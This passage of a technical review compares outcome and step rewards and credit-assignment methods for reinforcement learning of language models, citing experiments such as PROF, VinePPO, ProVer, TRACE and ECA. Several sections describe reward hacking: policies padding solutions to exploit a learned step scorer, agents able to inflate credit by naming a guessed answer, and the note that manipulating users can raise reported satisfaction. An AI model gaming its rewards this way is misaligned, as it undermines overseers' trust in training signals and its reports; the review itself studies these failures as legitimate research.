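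One of the flawed solutions, which the researchers picked as a bad case, answers how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice on each outing. The model correctly worked out six masks a day. It then wrote that there are two days in a day, multiplied six by two, and gave the correct answer of 12.

The model's starting point seems to matter at least as much as the reward. When the researchers added final-answer training to the model that had learned from human solutions, its answer error fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, and its trace error did not change significantly (11.4% to 12.1%). The prompted model, by contrast, had to learn its style of reasoning from its own output. Its early solutions contained so many flawed traces that the researchers did not reuse them in later rounds.

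Sound reasoning also made it more useful to let a model decline problems. When models could decline the 30% of problems where their best solution scored lowest, final-answer error on the rest fell by a factor of five for the model that imitated human solutions (from 14.1% to 2.7% with the PRM), but only by a factor of three for the prompted model trained on final answers. The researchers suggest that a reward model can estimate its confidence more accurately when the steps are reliable. The type of supervision made no clear difference on 633 harder pre-algebra problems from MATH, which was outside the training set, and the six systems tested there had error rates between 63% and 68%.

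The runs that began from human solutions, where the researchers tried all three filters, come closest to a pure comparison of rewards. The ORM and the PRM gave almost the same final-answer error, 12.7% and 12.9%. When each policy wrote only its single most probable solution, without voting, the PRM-trained policy failed on 34.4% of problems, the policy trained on final answers on 35.0%, and the ORM-trained policy on 31.2%. Step labels thus gave no advantage over an ORM here, but the PRM had learned from only 1,560 labelled solutions, while the ORM had 96 per training problem.

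### An outcome model that agreed with the step labels

Uesato and colleagues compared the ORM's predictions with human labels on a validation set of 913 steps. Surprisingly, although the ORM was trained only on outcome labels, its predictions matched the step labels 85% of the time and the outcome labels 77% of the time.

The ORM's role as a value estimate explains part of this, since it can rightly predict success after a good first line even if the solution fails later. But that doesn't explain the result at the last step, where the two labels differ only when a solution reaches the correct answer by flawed reasoning. The ORM's scores still matched the step labels more often there. It tended to give lower scores to these flawed solutions even though its training data labeled them correct.

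The researchers suspect that an ORM learns to recognise sound steps more easily than it learns to work out the answer internally and compare it with the solution's. Their ranking results fit this explanation. With the model that imitated human solutions, choosing by ORM instead of majority vote reduced trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. Trace error is measured only on solutions with correct answers, so the ORM must have responded to something besides the answer.

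In this experiment, the ORM was a better training reward than the final answers it learned from. When training started from the prompted model, replacing the final-answer filter with the ORM lowered final-answer error from 16.6% to 13.8% and trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%, without any step labels.

The fall in trace error depends on how disagreements between graders are counted. If a solution counts as flawed only when both graders found an error, the rates are 2.1% with the final-answer filter and 2.6% with the ORM, so the improvement comes entirely from errors that only one grader marked. The ORM filter was also stricter, keeping one in 96 solutions from the prompted model, while the final-answer filter kept every correct one.

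The researchers warn that the agreement between ORM scores and step labels may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to the right answer. In other fields a bad step can improve the outcome, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction, and training an ORM on that outcome would not teach it to score the step lower. Even within mathematics, the agreement may depend on how hard it is for the model to find the answer without reading the steps.

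### Learning to check steps from verdicts alone

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) tests a similar idea more directly, though it trains a model to judge solutions rather than write them. The verifier produces written reasoning, a valid or invalid label for each step, and a verdict, but only the verdict affects the reward.

With only 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions, this training raised Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score for locating first mistakes in ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. A related model without the "thinking" training rose from 63.8 to 77.7. The strongest earlier PRM in the comparison, with 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3. Outcome labels alone did not produce the gain, since the log-ratio method of Yuan and colleagues also uses only outcome labels and reached 26.7 on the same amount of data and 41.5 on 197,000 solutions.

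Outcome training improved the sibling model's step score by 13.9 points when the model could write out its reasoning before giving labels, but by only 0.7 points when it output the labels without any reasoning.

The transfer from verdicts to steps has other conditions:

- **A close link between steps and outcome.** On tasks where agents use tools, accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1% for the thinking model. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, which leaves no invalid step to find.
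- **A model that already checks its work.** Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at verdicts, but its step score peaked early and then declined. It may have learned to predict failure from a shortcut. A version of the same model that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved on both measures.

Although the thinking model got better at finding errors, its accuracy at choosing among eight solutions rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%. The experiment shows that outcome rewards can teach a model to check steps, but it does not show whether a policy trained against this verifier would reason better.

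### Step rewards inside GRPO

In 2024, Shao and colleagues compared outcome rewards with a reward for every step, using two versions of GRPO. In the step version, a PRM scores each step of every solution in the group. The program subtracts the mean of all these scores and divides by their standard deviation. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later steps:

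$$\hat A_{i,t}=\sum_{j:\,e_j\ge t}\tilde r_{i,j}$$

Here *r̃*ᵢⱼ is the normalised score of step *j* in solution *i*, and *e*ⱼ is the position of that step's last token.

Suppose the three lines of the 49 kg kennel solution have normalised scores of +1, −1 and −1. The first line's tokens get 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, the second line's get −1 − 1 = −2, and the third line's get −1. The second line, which contains the mistake, gets the largest penalty, and outcome rewards can't single it out like this. But the harmless first line is still penalised, because the scores of later steps count towards it.

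The sum also depends on the number of steps. Ten steps that each score +0.5 give the first token an advantage of +5, while five such steps give it +2.5. A policy can therefore increase the sum by adding steps that the PRM rates above average.

Shao and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with rewards for answers and with rewards for steps, then measured its accuracy on GSM8K and MATH. The step version did better on both. They published the result as training curves, without figures for the final difference or the variation between runs. Both versions used learned reward models, so the experiment doesn't show that step rewards beat an answer checker. The step scores may not have required any human labels, since the researchers followed *Math-Shepherd*, which derives step labels from final answers, in building their reward-model data.

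### A very small model with exact step checks

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, rewarded steps without a learned PRM by using the calculations in GSM8K's human-written solutions. A program compares each of the model's steps with these calculations, and the reward is the share that match, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on 7,473 problems for five passes, with five rollouts per problem, and also tried weighted mixtures of the step reward and the final-answer reward.

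| Weight of step reward | Test accuracy | Valid traces | Deviation from reference length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.13% | 56% | 3.00 steps |
| 0 (final answer only) | 53.75% | 40% | 3.64 steps |
| 0.1 | 49.30% | – | – |
| 0.5 | 57.40% | – | – |
| 0.9 | 61.10% | 60% | 3.49 steps |
| 1 (steps only) | 63.73% | 22% | 6.49 steps |

Accuracy covers all 1,319 test problems, while the last two columns cover only 45 questions.

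The ten-point lead of step rewards over final-answer rewards is too large to be explained by the choice of test problems, which would typically shift it by about two points. But each row comes from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown. Palandye and colleagues suggest that the drop at a weight of 0.1 occurred because the two rewards conflicted, but variation between runs could also have caused it.

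One likely reason for the lead is partial credit. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, all five rollouts fail in 59% of groups, and a final-answer reward provides no gradient from those groups. Step rewards can still differ between failed rollouts. The last calculation in a GSM8K solution usually gives the final answer, so the step reward already includes much of the outcome reward.

The results for reasoning contradict the abstract's claim that step rewards produce more valid steps. The model rewarded only for steps had the fewest valid traces, 22%, compared with 40% for the model trained on final answers. Its solutions were long and often inconsistent. If it answered even half of these 45 questions correctly, more than a quarter of its solutions must have had a correct answer but an invalid trace. A smaller share of its steps matched the reference, 64% compared with 77% for the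 outcome-trained model, which is hard to explain because it was rewarded for exactly that share. Adding a 10% weight for the final answer seems to have corrected most of this, with 60% of traces valid, but on 45 questions the difference between 22% and 60% is only 17 solutions.

### Blending the rewards or filtering the rollouts

With larger models and harder mathematics, developers usually have no reference calculations and must rely on a learned PRM. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of adding a PRM to GRPO. The first, blending, adds a solution's average step score to its final-answer reward. The second, called PROF, uses the step scores only to choose which rollouts to train on, so the reward still depends only on the final answer. The policy generates more rollouts than training will use, and PROF ranks the correct and incorrect ones separately. It keeps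 the correct rollouts with the highest average step scores, and either a random selection of the incorrect ones or those with the lowest scores, while keeping the two groups as equal in size as possible.

The training problems came from a collection of nearly 860,000, and the PRM had seven billion parameters. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Policy | Final answer only | Blended | Filtered, correct rollouts only | Filtered, both groups |
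|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

Blending step scores with final-answer rewards did worse than final-answer rewards alone for all three policies. The blended policy learned to write long, repetitive solutions that raised its average step score, and its output lost nearly all its variety. The gap was largest for Llama, whose solutions probably looked least like those the PRM had learned from. For the larger Qwen model, over 90% of the gap came from two competition benchmarks, AIME and AMC. On the other three benchmarks, the blended and outcome-only policies scored within half a point of each other.

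Filtering removes most of the incentive to exploit the PRM, because a high step score never raises the reward of a wrong answer. The benefit over outcome-only training was modest, at most 1.8 points for the larger Qwen model and 3.0 for the smaller one. The gain of over 4% in the conference abstract by Ye and colleagues is relative to blending.

They also had Claude look for flaws in solutions with correct answers. It found flaws in 26% of such solutions from the larger Qwen model before any training, 8% after outcome-only training, and 6% after filtering. The samples may not be fully comparable, but they suggest that final-answer rewards alone removed most of the flawed solutions.

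A formula from the same paper shows how that could happen. Let *α* be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning and *ε* the chance that flawed reasoning reaches the correct answer anyway. If sound reasoning always succeeds, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\alpha+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)=(1-\varepsilon)\alpha+\varepsilon$$

Ye and colleagues emphasise the term *ε*(1 − *α*), which is the reward for flawed reasoning. But if *ε* stays fixed, the expected reward can rise only if *α* rises. With *ε* = 0.1, raising *α* from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces the share of flawed solutions among the correct answers from 29% to 9%. However, training may also raise *ε* by teaching the policy unsound methods that often reach the right answer.

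The filter was only moderately good at detecting flaws. Discarding the lower-scoring half of the correct solutions removed 66% of the flawed ones, whereas discarding half at random would have removed 50%. About 18% of the remaining solutions were still flawed. This may be why filtering changed the final flaw rate so little.

### Agents that search for answers

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Process vs. Outcome Reward*, studied agents that answer questions by writing search queries, extracting evidence from the results, and then stating an answer. They had GPT-4o explore different sequences of these actions and scored each action by how well its continuations ended:

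$$Q_t=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}v_i\,\alpha^{n_i}$$

Here *v*ᵢ measures how closely the answer from continuation *i* matches the reference, *n*ᵢ is the total number of steps, and *α*, which is at most 1, lowers the score of long routes. This produced 13,289 pairs of better and worse actions from 4,603 questions. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the pairs with DPO.

The resulting agent's answers exactly matched the reference answers 34.4% of the time on average across five benchmarks. Search-R1, an agent trained by reinforcement learning on final answers, reached 32.8% after training on 90,000 questions. When Zhang and colleagues applied Search-R1's method to the roughly 5,000 questions they had used for step rewards, the trained model scored only 21.3%, slightly below the untrained model's 22.0%.

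That last comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of step rewards. The outcome method reached 32.0% with 10,000 questions, and the other 80,000 added less than a point. Its much lower result with 5,000 questions looks more like a run that failed or stopped too early than the limit of what a model can learn from that many questions.

The two methods also differ in more than the reward, since one learns offline from GPT-4o's actions and the other learns from the policy's own rollouts. Copying GPT-4o can't explain the whole gain, because a model that only imitated the preferred actions reached just 23.9%. But the experiment can't separate the effect of step rewards from the effects of DPO or the stronger model's exploration. The step scores are themselves estimated from final answers, as in methods that assign credit within a policy's own solutions.

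### Equal compute and unequal information

The studies count the cost of training in different ways, and most leave something out.

| Study | Comparison of computing cost | Other differences | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | Similar amounts of sampled text, but reward models cost extra | Strictness of the filter, number of labels | Answers and human-graded traces |
| Shao and colleagues | No figures | Two different learned scorers | Answers |
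| Palandye and colleagues | Same number of problems, rollouts and updates | Access to reference calculations | Answers and 45 traces |
| Ye and colleagues | Matched in one experiment | Selection of rollouts | Answers and traces judged by Claude |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPU hours for training | Algorithm, source of the actions | Answers |

Only Ye and colleagues tried to match total compute. Both methods generated 16 rollouts per problem. Outcome-only GRPO trained on all 16, while PROF trained on eight and also ran the PRM. They count training on a rollout as three times the compute of generating it. If scoring a rollout takes as much compute as generating it, the totals are 16 + 3 × 16 = 64 units for GRPO and 16 + 3 × 8 + 16 = 56 for PROF. PROF still led by almost two points, and its advantage was clearest on problems the original model had never solved. This is the best evidence that step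 information improves answers at equal compute, although the calculation leaves out the resources needed to build the PRM.

The search agent trained on step rewards also reached higher accuracy than Search-R1 in fewer GPU hours, but that count covers only the researchers' own four processors and excludes the computation GPT-4o used to produce the data. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, the ORM required the most computation, since training it took about 20 times as many steps as imitating the human solutions.

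The half-billion-parameter experiment shows why equal compute is not enough for a fair comparison. Both rewards were tested with the same number of rollouts and updates, so compute differed only because step rewards encouraged longer solutions. But the step reward used every intermediate result of a human solution, while the outcome reward used only the final number. The ten-point gap is therefore evidence that extra correct information helps a small model find answers. A developer without reference solutions would have to get that information from a learned PRM, and mixing one into the reward made all three larger policies worse.

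## Experiments on assigning credit within a solution from its final result

A developer who has an answer checker but no step labels can still estimate which steps in a solution mattered by generating new continuations from different points and checking their final answers. A step's credit is its advantage, which is how much the policy's chance of success changes from before the step to after it. Jia and colleagues proved that advantages are sound step rewards, so the remaining difficulty is measuring them.

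Suppose a policy reaches the right answer in 6 of 8 continuations that start just before a step and in 1 of 8 that start just after it. The estimated credit of the step is

$$\hat A=\tfrac18-\tfrac68=-0.625,\qquad \text{standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{8}+\frac{0.125\times0.875}{8}}\approx0.19$$

The estimate is more than three standard errors below zero, so the step almost certainly lowered the chance of success. Few steps have such clear effects. If a step raises the chance of success from 0.50 to 0.55, eight continuations on each side give a standard error of about 0.25, which is five times the effect. Reducing the standard error to 0.025, half the effect, would take about 800 continuations on each side. A single estimate is therefore an unreliable measure of a step's effect, although training averages this noise over many rollouts.

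If the policy solves a problem 40% of the time, these credits add up to 0.60 over all the steps of a correct solution, whereas subtracting a group average gives about 0.60 to every token.

### Sampling again from intermediate points

VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al.) is PPO without a critic. At each step of a rollout, the current policy generates several continuations, and their average reward estimates the value at that point. Every token in a step then gets that step's credit. With text, returning to an earlier point requires only feeding the first part of the solution back into the model. The policy does not train on the continuations.

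The researchers also used continuations to check PPO's critic. Its value estimates were biased, and it ranked alternative next steps barely better than chance. This may explain why GRPO lost so little by dropping the critic.

The VinePPO experiments used models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K and MATH with 64 rollouts per problem for every method. PPO was tuned extensively first, and VinePPO then used the same settings, which makes the comparison fairer than most. VinePPO outperformed PPO, GRPO and RLOO. Each of its updates usually took longer, but it reached the other methods' best accuracy up to 3.0 times faster. It also generalized better than PPO, scoring higher on test problems at the same training accuracy.

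The count of 64 rollouts leaves out the continuations. With ten steps and eight continuations per step, they add about 36 solutions' worth of text per rollout, as much as *Math-Shepherd*'s step labels require. That is practical for school arithmetic, but a reasoning trace of 23,000 tokens would need more than 800,000 extra tokens.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning*, also train the policy on the continuations. The policy attempts a problem until one rollout fails, then returns to a point inside that rollout and writes four new endings. They compare the four rewards as GRPO does and train the policy only on the new text. Because the endings share a beginning, differences in reward can come only from what follows it. The batch also includes four ordinary rollouts from the start of the problem.

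The researchers tested two ways of choosing the restart point. Random-Reset Policy Optimization (RRPO) picks a step of the failed rollout at random. Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO) has the policy look for its own first mistake and restarts just before it. Their theory covers an older algorithm with a perfect way of finding improvable points. In that setting, if a tenth of the points offer a clearly better action, restarting only from those takes a hundredth as many samples as restarting at random, and the guaranteed improvement per update is about five times as large.

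They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten benchmarks. SRPO scored highest on seven benchmarks with Qwen and six with OLMo, while RRPO did about as well as GRPO. However, the Qwen model did not improve on olympiad problems, the kind it had trained on, solving 26.0% before training, 25.0% after GRPO and 25.5% after SRPO. Its large gains were in other subjects, such as physics, where its score rose from 26.6% to 45.5%, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points between runs. A change in how the model approaches or formats its answers could produce that pattern, so these results are weak evidence that better credit assignment taught it mathematics.

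The results are clearer in coding, where SRPO reached the same pass rates as GRPO and RRPO two to three times faster. The evaluation used the 383 training problems with different unit tests, so it did not measure performance on new problems. The researchers also compared the OLMo model's restart points with what Claude Opus 4.5 judged to be the first mistake. About half of the restarts came before the mistake. From those points, at least one of four new endings succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the mistake was kept.

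### Testing a judge's guess

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes ProVer, which uses an outside model to decide where to resample. It works on agents that act over many turns, in groups where some but fewer than half of the rollouts succeed. A judge, GPT-5.4-mini, reads one successful rollout, searches the failed ones for recurring difficulties, and proposes a segment of up to four turns that may have led to the success. ProVer restores the environment to its state before the segment and runs eight continuations, then does the same from the state after it. If the success rate is higher after the segment, ProVer adds this measured difference, rather than a score from the judge, to the GRPO advantage of the segment's tokens.

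The researchers tested ProVer on simulated household tasks, a simulated shopping website, and questions that require searching a collection of documents. The table gives average success over the three.

| Method | 2-billion-parameter policy | 4-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
| GRPO with as many extra rollouts as ProVer | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| Resampling at fixed boundaries | 50.5% | 60.6% |
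| Credit directly from a judge's scores | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| ProVer | 59.4% | 64.4% |

The second row shows that ProVer's benefit depends on the judge's choice of segment, not just on running more rollouts. When the researchers picked segments at random for the larger policy and tested them in the same way, the average was 59.7%, no better than GRPO. The judge doesn't have to be especially strong. A judge with nine billion parameters brought the average to 62.8%, and the full GPT-5.4 did worse as a judge than its "mini" version.

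ProVer ignores negative estimates, so it gives too much credit. If the policy succeeds half the time and each side has eight continuations, a segment with no effect gets a positive estimate in about 40% of cases. The resulting bonus averages 0.10 over all segments with no effect. A good judge reduces this problem by proposing fewer useless segments. The reported variation comes from repeated tests of the trained policies, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary across training runs.

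### Repairing the critic for long traces

A critic takes far less compute than sampling continuations because it estimates every value in a single pass over the text. Developers at ByteDance argued in 2025 that better training can fix critics' failures on long reasoning traces. Their first method, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), addresses two faults. One is that the critic usually starts as a copy of a reward model, which learned to score finished responses and misjudges unfinished ones. VC-PPO therefore trains the critic on rollouts from the initial policy before updating the policy.

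The other fault is that the final reward's influence shrinks over long rollouts at the common setting *λ* = 0.95, so the critic learns early values mainly from its own later estimates. VC-PPO trains the critic with *λ* = 1, which fits every value to the actual outcome, and keeps a lower *λ* for the policy to limit noise.

VAPO, the same group's next method, also adjusts the policy's *λ* to the length *l* of the response:

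$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{0.05\,l}$$

For 1,000 tokens this gives 0.98, and for 20,000 tokens it gives 0.999, so the estimate looks ahead over roughly a twentieth of the response at any length. Starting from the same 32-billion-parameter model as DAPO, VAPO reached about 60% on AIME 2024, compared with DAPO's 50%. VAPO also trained the policy to imitate its correct rollouts, so the critic may not account for the whole difference. The tests by Kazemnejad and colleagues showed that critics from standard PPO training were poor, but VAPO's result suggests that a better-trained critic is useful even for long traces.

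### Token rewards from a model trained on outcomes

PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards, 2025) gets token rewards from the log-ratio score of Yuan and colleagues, which compares the probabilities that a trained model and a reference model give to each token. It adds these token rewards to the final-answer reward. Its main addition is to keep training the scoring model, because a fixed one would become less reliable as the policy's text drifted away from the text the scoring model was trained on. The answer checker labels each batch of rollouts, and the scoring model learns from these labels before it rewards the policy. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PRIME reported that training was 2.5 times as fast as with final-answer rewards alone and that the final reward was 6.9% higher.

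OREAL, another method from 2025, trains the policy to imitate correct rollouts and applies a rescaled penalty to incorrect ones. A token-level model, trained only on outcomes, estimates which tokens mattered most and gives them more weight in the update.

Both methods work without continuations, but neither checks whether changing a highly scored token would have changed the result. When a score is wrong, the reward reinforces the wrong tokens.

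### Credit from the model's own computations

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEPO*, look for credit in the policy's internal activity. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that translates a language model's internal state at each token into a large set of features, most of them inactive at any one time. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. For each token, SAEPO finds the tokens with the most similar features in the other rollouts on the same problem. It averages the similarity over the correct rollouts, *s*⁺, and over the incorrect ones, *s*⁻, and gives the token the score

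$$S=\frac{2\min(C,I)}{C+I}\,(s^+-s^-)$$

where *C* and *I* are the numbers of correct and incorrect rollouts. The fraction is 1 for an even split of eight and 0.5 when two of eight are correct. The program normalises the score and adds it to the usual advantage.

In the kennel problem, a line that multiplies by three dogs should score well, because similar lines occur mainly in correct rollouts. The word "together" should score near zero. But a harmless habit also scores well if it happens to be more common in the correct rollouts. SAEPO also needs at least one correct and one incorrect rollout, so it gives no credit when every rollout is incorrect.

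Zhao and colleagues report average gains of up to 6.63% on mathematics and 5.57% on code over the same algorithms without SAEPO, using policies with between 1.7 billion and 7 billion parameters. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning (2026)* uses a signal that takes even less computation, the probability the model gave to its own words. Where an agent's response was improbable relative to the rest of the rollout, the method relies more on comparisons between single steps and less on the result of the whole rollout. It had the best average success rates among the methods compared, with policies of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

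Self-distillation uses a copy of the model that has extra information. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SRPO*, call their version Self-Reflective Policy Optimization, which is unrelated to the reset method with the same abbreviation. After an attempt, the model sees the outcome and writes a short reflection, usually two to five points, on what went wrong or right. The program puts the reflection in front of the original problem and shows both to the copy, which acts as the teacher. The policy writes a new rollout without the reflection, and the teacher rates every token in it. The reward for token *t* is

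$$r_t=\log\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)-\log\pi(y_t)$$

minus the average over all tokens. Suppose the policy gave a token a probability of 0.2. If the teacher gives it 0.6, the difference is log 3 = +1.10, and if the teacher gives it 0.05, the difference is −1.39.

With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method reached 73.3% on AIME 2024 and used about 3.8 times less computation than GRPO. Liu and colleagues call the reward "unhackable" because a high reward always means the teacher assigns the text a high probability. This doesn't protect against the teacher's own mistakes. In this stage of training, the checker's verdict reaches the policy only through the reflection, so a reflection that misidentifies the faulty step misdirects the rewards for the whole rollout. The researchers say the method provides a denser signal rather than a precise account of which steps caused the result.

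### Why agents make credit harder to assign

An agent that uses tools produces much longer rollouts. Zhang gives typical figures of 20 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens for repairing software, and up to a million tokens for operating a desktop computer. One wrong command on the third turn can ruin the rest of the rollout, and GRPO then penalises dozens of sensible actions as much as the wrong command.

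Length is one difficulty, and restoring the environment's state is another. A web page may have changed since the agent's first visit, and a database or program may have an internal state that never appears in the transcript. Feeding the text back into the model doesn't restore any of this, and restarting a software environment can take seconds or minutes. Luck also affects the tool's reply. A poor search query may happen to return a useful page, which raises the chance of success. An agent may also be right to run a test that finds nothing, since it could not have known the result in advance.

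Outcome rewards can also encourage repetition. Zhang describes an "echo trap", in which agents keep making the same tool call because the reward doesn't distinguish useful calls from redundant ones. In *Evidence-Based Credit Assignment for Search-Augmented Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured repetition in a 3-billion-parameter search agent. Before training, 24% of its rollouts contained a repeated query. Training raised the share to 42% with GRPO and 54% with RLOO. In a 7-billion-parameter agent, it stayed below 8.5% with every method, so the problem may be mostly limited to small models.

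### Scoring searches by the reference answer

Training questions come with reference answers, so a program can ask after every tool call how probable the right answer has become. Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, give the transcript so far to a frozen copy of the initial model and compute the average log-probability of the tokens in the reference answer. Let *d*ₖ be the negative of this number after *k* tool calls, plus a small constant. It measures how far the model still is from predicting the answer. The credit for the next call is

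$$\delta_k=\log\frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A call that halves the distance from 0.2 to 0.1 receives a credit of log 2 = 0.69, while one that reduces it from 5.1 to 5.0 receives only 0.02. The credits add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the first distance to the last, so extra calls that bring no information cannot raise the total. Some calls help only later, such as a search that lists a link the agent must open to find the evidence. TRACE therefore credits each call with the average progress over the next few calls, which weakens the guarantee against adding uninformative calls. It adds this credit to the GRPO advantage.

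On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult search questions, accuracy rose from 7.2% to 35.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 8.4% to 42.6% for a 30-billion-parameter model that uses about 3 billion parameters at a time. These figures compare the trained agents with the untrained models, so they don't separate the effect of turn-level credit from that of the rest of the reinforcement learning.

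TRACE scores the whole transcript, including the agent's own reasoning, so an agent could make the answer look more probable just by mentioning it as a guess. Wang and colleagues' Evidence-based Credit Assignment (ECA) prevents this by showing the scoring model only the question and the documents found so far. In the better of its two versions, a search's credit is the total change in the answer's average log-probability from just before that search to the end. If the log-probability starts at −8 and is −4, −7 and −7 after three searches, the searches get credits of +1, −3 and 0. The first gets little credit because the documents from the second made the answer less probable. ECA gives no positive credit to a search that returns only documents the agent has already seen.

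The program scales the credit against other rollouts on the same question, limits it to between -0.2 and 0.2, and adds it to the GRPO advantage for the reasoning just before the search and for the search itself. The table gives the average share of exact answers on seven question-answering benchmarks.

| Method | 3-billion-parameter policy | 7-billion-parameter policy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.2% | 37.8% |
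| RLOO | 35.4% | 40.6% |
| ECA | 38.2% | 42.6% |

The gain over GRPO is 1.0 point for the smaller policy and 4.8 for the larger one, which has 7 billion parameters. But RLOO and GRPO assign credit in the same coarse way, and their scores still differ by 1.8 points for the smaller policy and 2.7 for the larger, with a different method ahead each time. The 1.0-point gain is smaller than either difference, so it could be chance. The 4.8-point gain is more convincing, although part of it may reflect an unusually weak GRPO run.

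ECA's most distinctive benefit should come from questions the agent never answers correctly. In the smaller policy's training run, all eight rollouts failed in 3,285 of the 8,192 question groups, or 40%. GRPO learns nothing from these groups, while ECA found differences between the searches in 97.8% of them. A variant that applied the credit only to the words of the query, not to the reasoning before it, found differences in 98.0% of such groups. Yet its accuracy was 35.3%, below GRPO's, so having a signal where GRPO has none doesn't guarantee better training.

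The ECA experiments allowed at most three searches per question, so they did not test the long rollouts that make credit assignment hardest. Wang and colleagues also point out that a document can supply a necessary intermediate fact without immediately making the final answer more probable.

### Measured effects and plausible scores

Of the 69 papers in Zhang's survey, 40 concern agents or a mix of agents and reasoning, 23 concern reasoning within a single response, and 6 concern several agents working together. Zhang's main warning is that the scores in these papers may not measure an action's effect. An experiment can measure it by restoring the state before the action, trying the action and an alternative, and letting the same policy continue from both. The average difference in reward is then an unbiased estimate of the action's effect under those conditions. Other scores may be useful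 for training, but they are predictions or proxies until someone checks them against such an experiment.

Records alone are not enough to determine an action's effect, as a small example shows. Suppose a website has two equally common hidden versions, and the agent always uses the search box in the first and the menu in the second. It succeeds every time. If the search box would have worked in both versions but the menu would have failed in the first, using the search box raises the average success rate by 50 percentage points. If the menu would have worked in both but the search box would have failed in the second, using the search box lowers the rate by the same amount. The records are identical in both cases, so no analysis of them can determine even whether the search box helps or harms.

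Among the agent methods here, ProVer comes closest to Zhang's standard because it restores the environment both before and after a segment. It compares the segment with what the policy would otherwise do, and assumes that the environment responds the same way each time. VinePPO and the reset methods meet the standard approximately. Zhang cites evidence that feeding text back into a model does not exactly reproduce the model's state when it wrote the text, and recommends repeating supposedly identical continuations to measure the difference.

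A counterexample is *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models (2026)*, which uses a model to estimate the probability that each step made progress and adds a credit based on these estimates to the advantage. Scoring a fifty-step rollout takes a few seconds, and the method works even when every rollout fails. But the credit depends on a model's assessment of the transcript. In ProVer's experiments, using a judge's assessment directly as credit did worse on average than using a judge to choose what to test.

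### Gains against cost

The methods differ most in how much extra work they add to training:

| Method | Main extra work | Largest policy tested (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| VinePPO | Several continuations from every step | 7 billion |
| SRPO (resets) | A discarded failure and a search for its first mistake | 14 billion |
| ProVer | 16 continuations for each group it tests, and a judge | 4 billion |
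| VAPO | A critic | 32 billion |
| PRIME | A scoring model that keeps training | 7 billion |
| SAEPO | Comparing features between rollouts | 7 billion |
| Self-reflection | Reflections and scores from the teacher | 8 billion |
| TRACE | Scoring the answer after every tool call | 30 billion |
| ECA | Scoring the answer after every search | 7 billion |

In ProVer's comparison, choosing where to resample mattered more than resampling a lot. For the 4-billion-parameter policy, the fixed-boundary method generated 78% more text than GRPO on the household tasks, but its average over the three environments was only 0.4 points higher. ProVer generated 2% to 17% more text than GRPO and gained 4.3 points. ProVer also takes extra time to restore environments and wait for the judge, so its training steps took 10% longer than GRPO's on the household tasks and 62% longer on the search questions. The judge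 cost only about $4 to $11 per run of 100 steps.

Few papers thoroughly compare their method with one that gives the whole rollout a single score. Of the 42 papers Zhang examined in full, 40 included such a comparison, but only 19 used the same model, data and budget throughout. Ten repeated the training to measure how much the results varied, and 21 reported no measure of uncertainty.

Most of the evidence comes from policies with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Small policies fail and repeat themselves more often, which gives finer-grained credit assignment more to correct, so the gains may be smaller for larger policies. However, ECA helped the larger of its two policies more, and its scoring model improves along with the policy.

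Nobody has yet measured systematically whether a fixed amount of computation is better used for more rollouts with coarse credit or fewer rollouts with fine credit. Zhang expects finer credit to become worthwhile as rollouts get longer. ProVer's results fit that expectation, but testing it would require varying task length while holding total computation constant.

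## What large training runs with final-answer rewards have shown

DeepSeek-R1 started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. This model is far larger than the policies in the credit-assignment experiments. A run on that scale can show that a training method keeps working over thousands of updates, but not why it works, because the developers choose the pretraining data, the problems, the length limit and the algorithm along with the reward. Isolating the reward's effect would require a second run with only the reward changed, which would usually cost too much.

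### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. The developers skipped the usual stage of training the model to imitate written solutions because they suspected that human solutions, which often leave out reflection and checking, would limit the model's exploration. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags, and it did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

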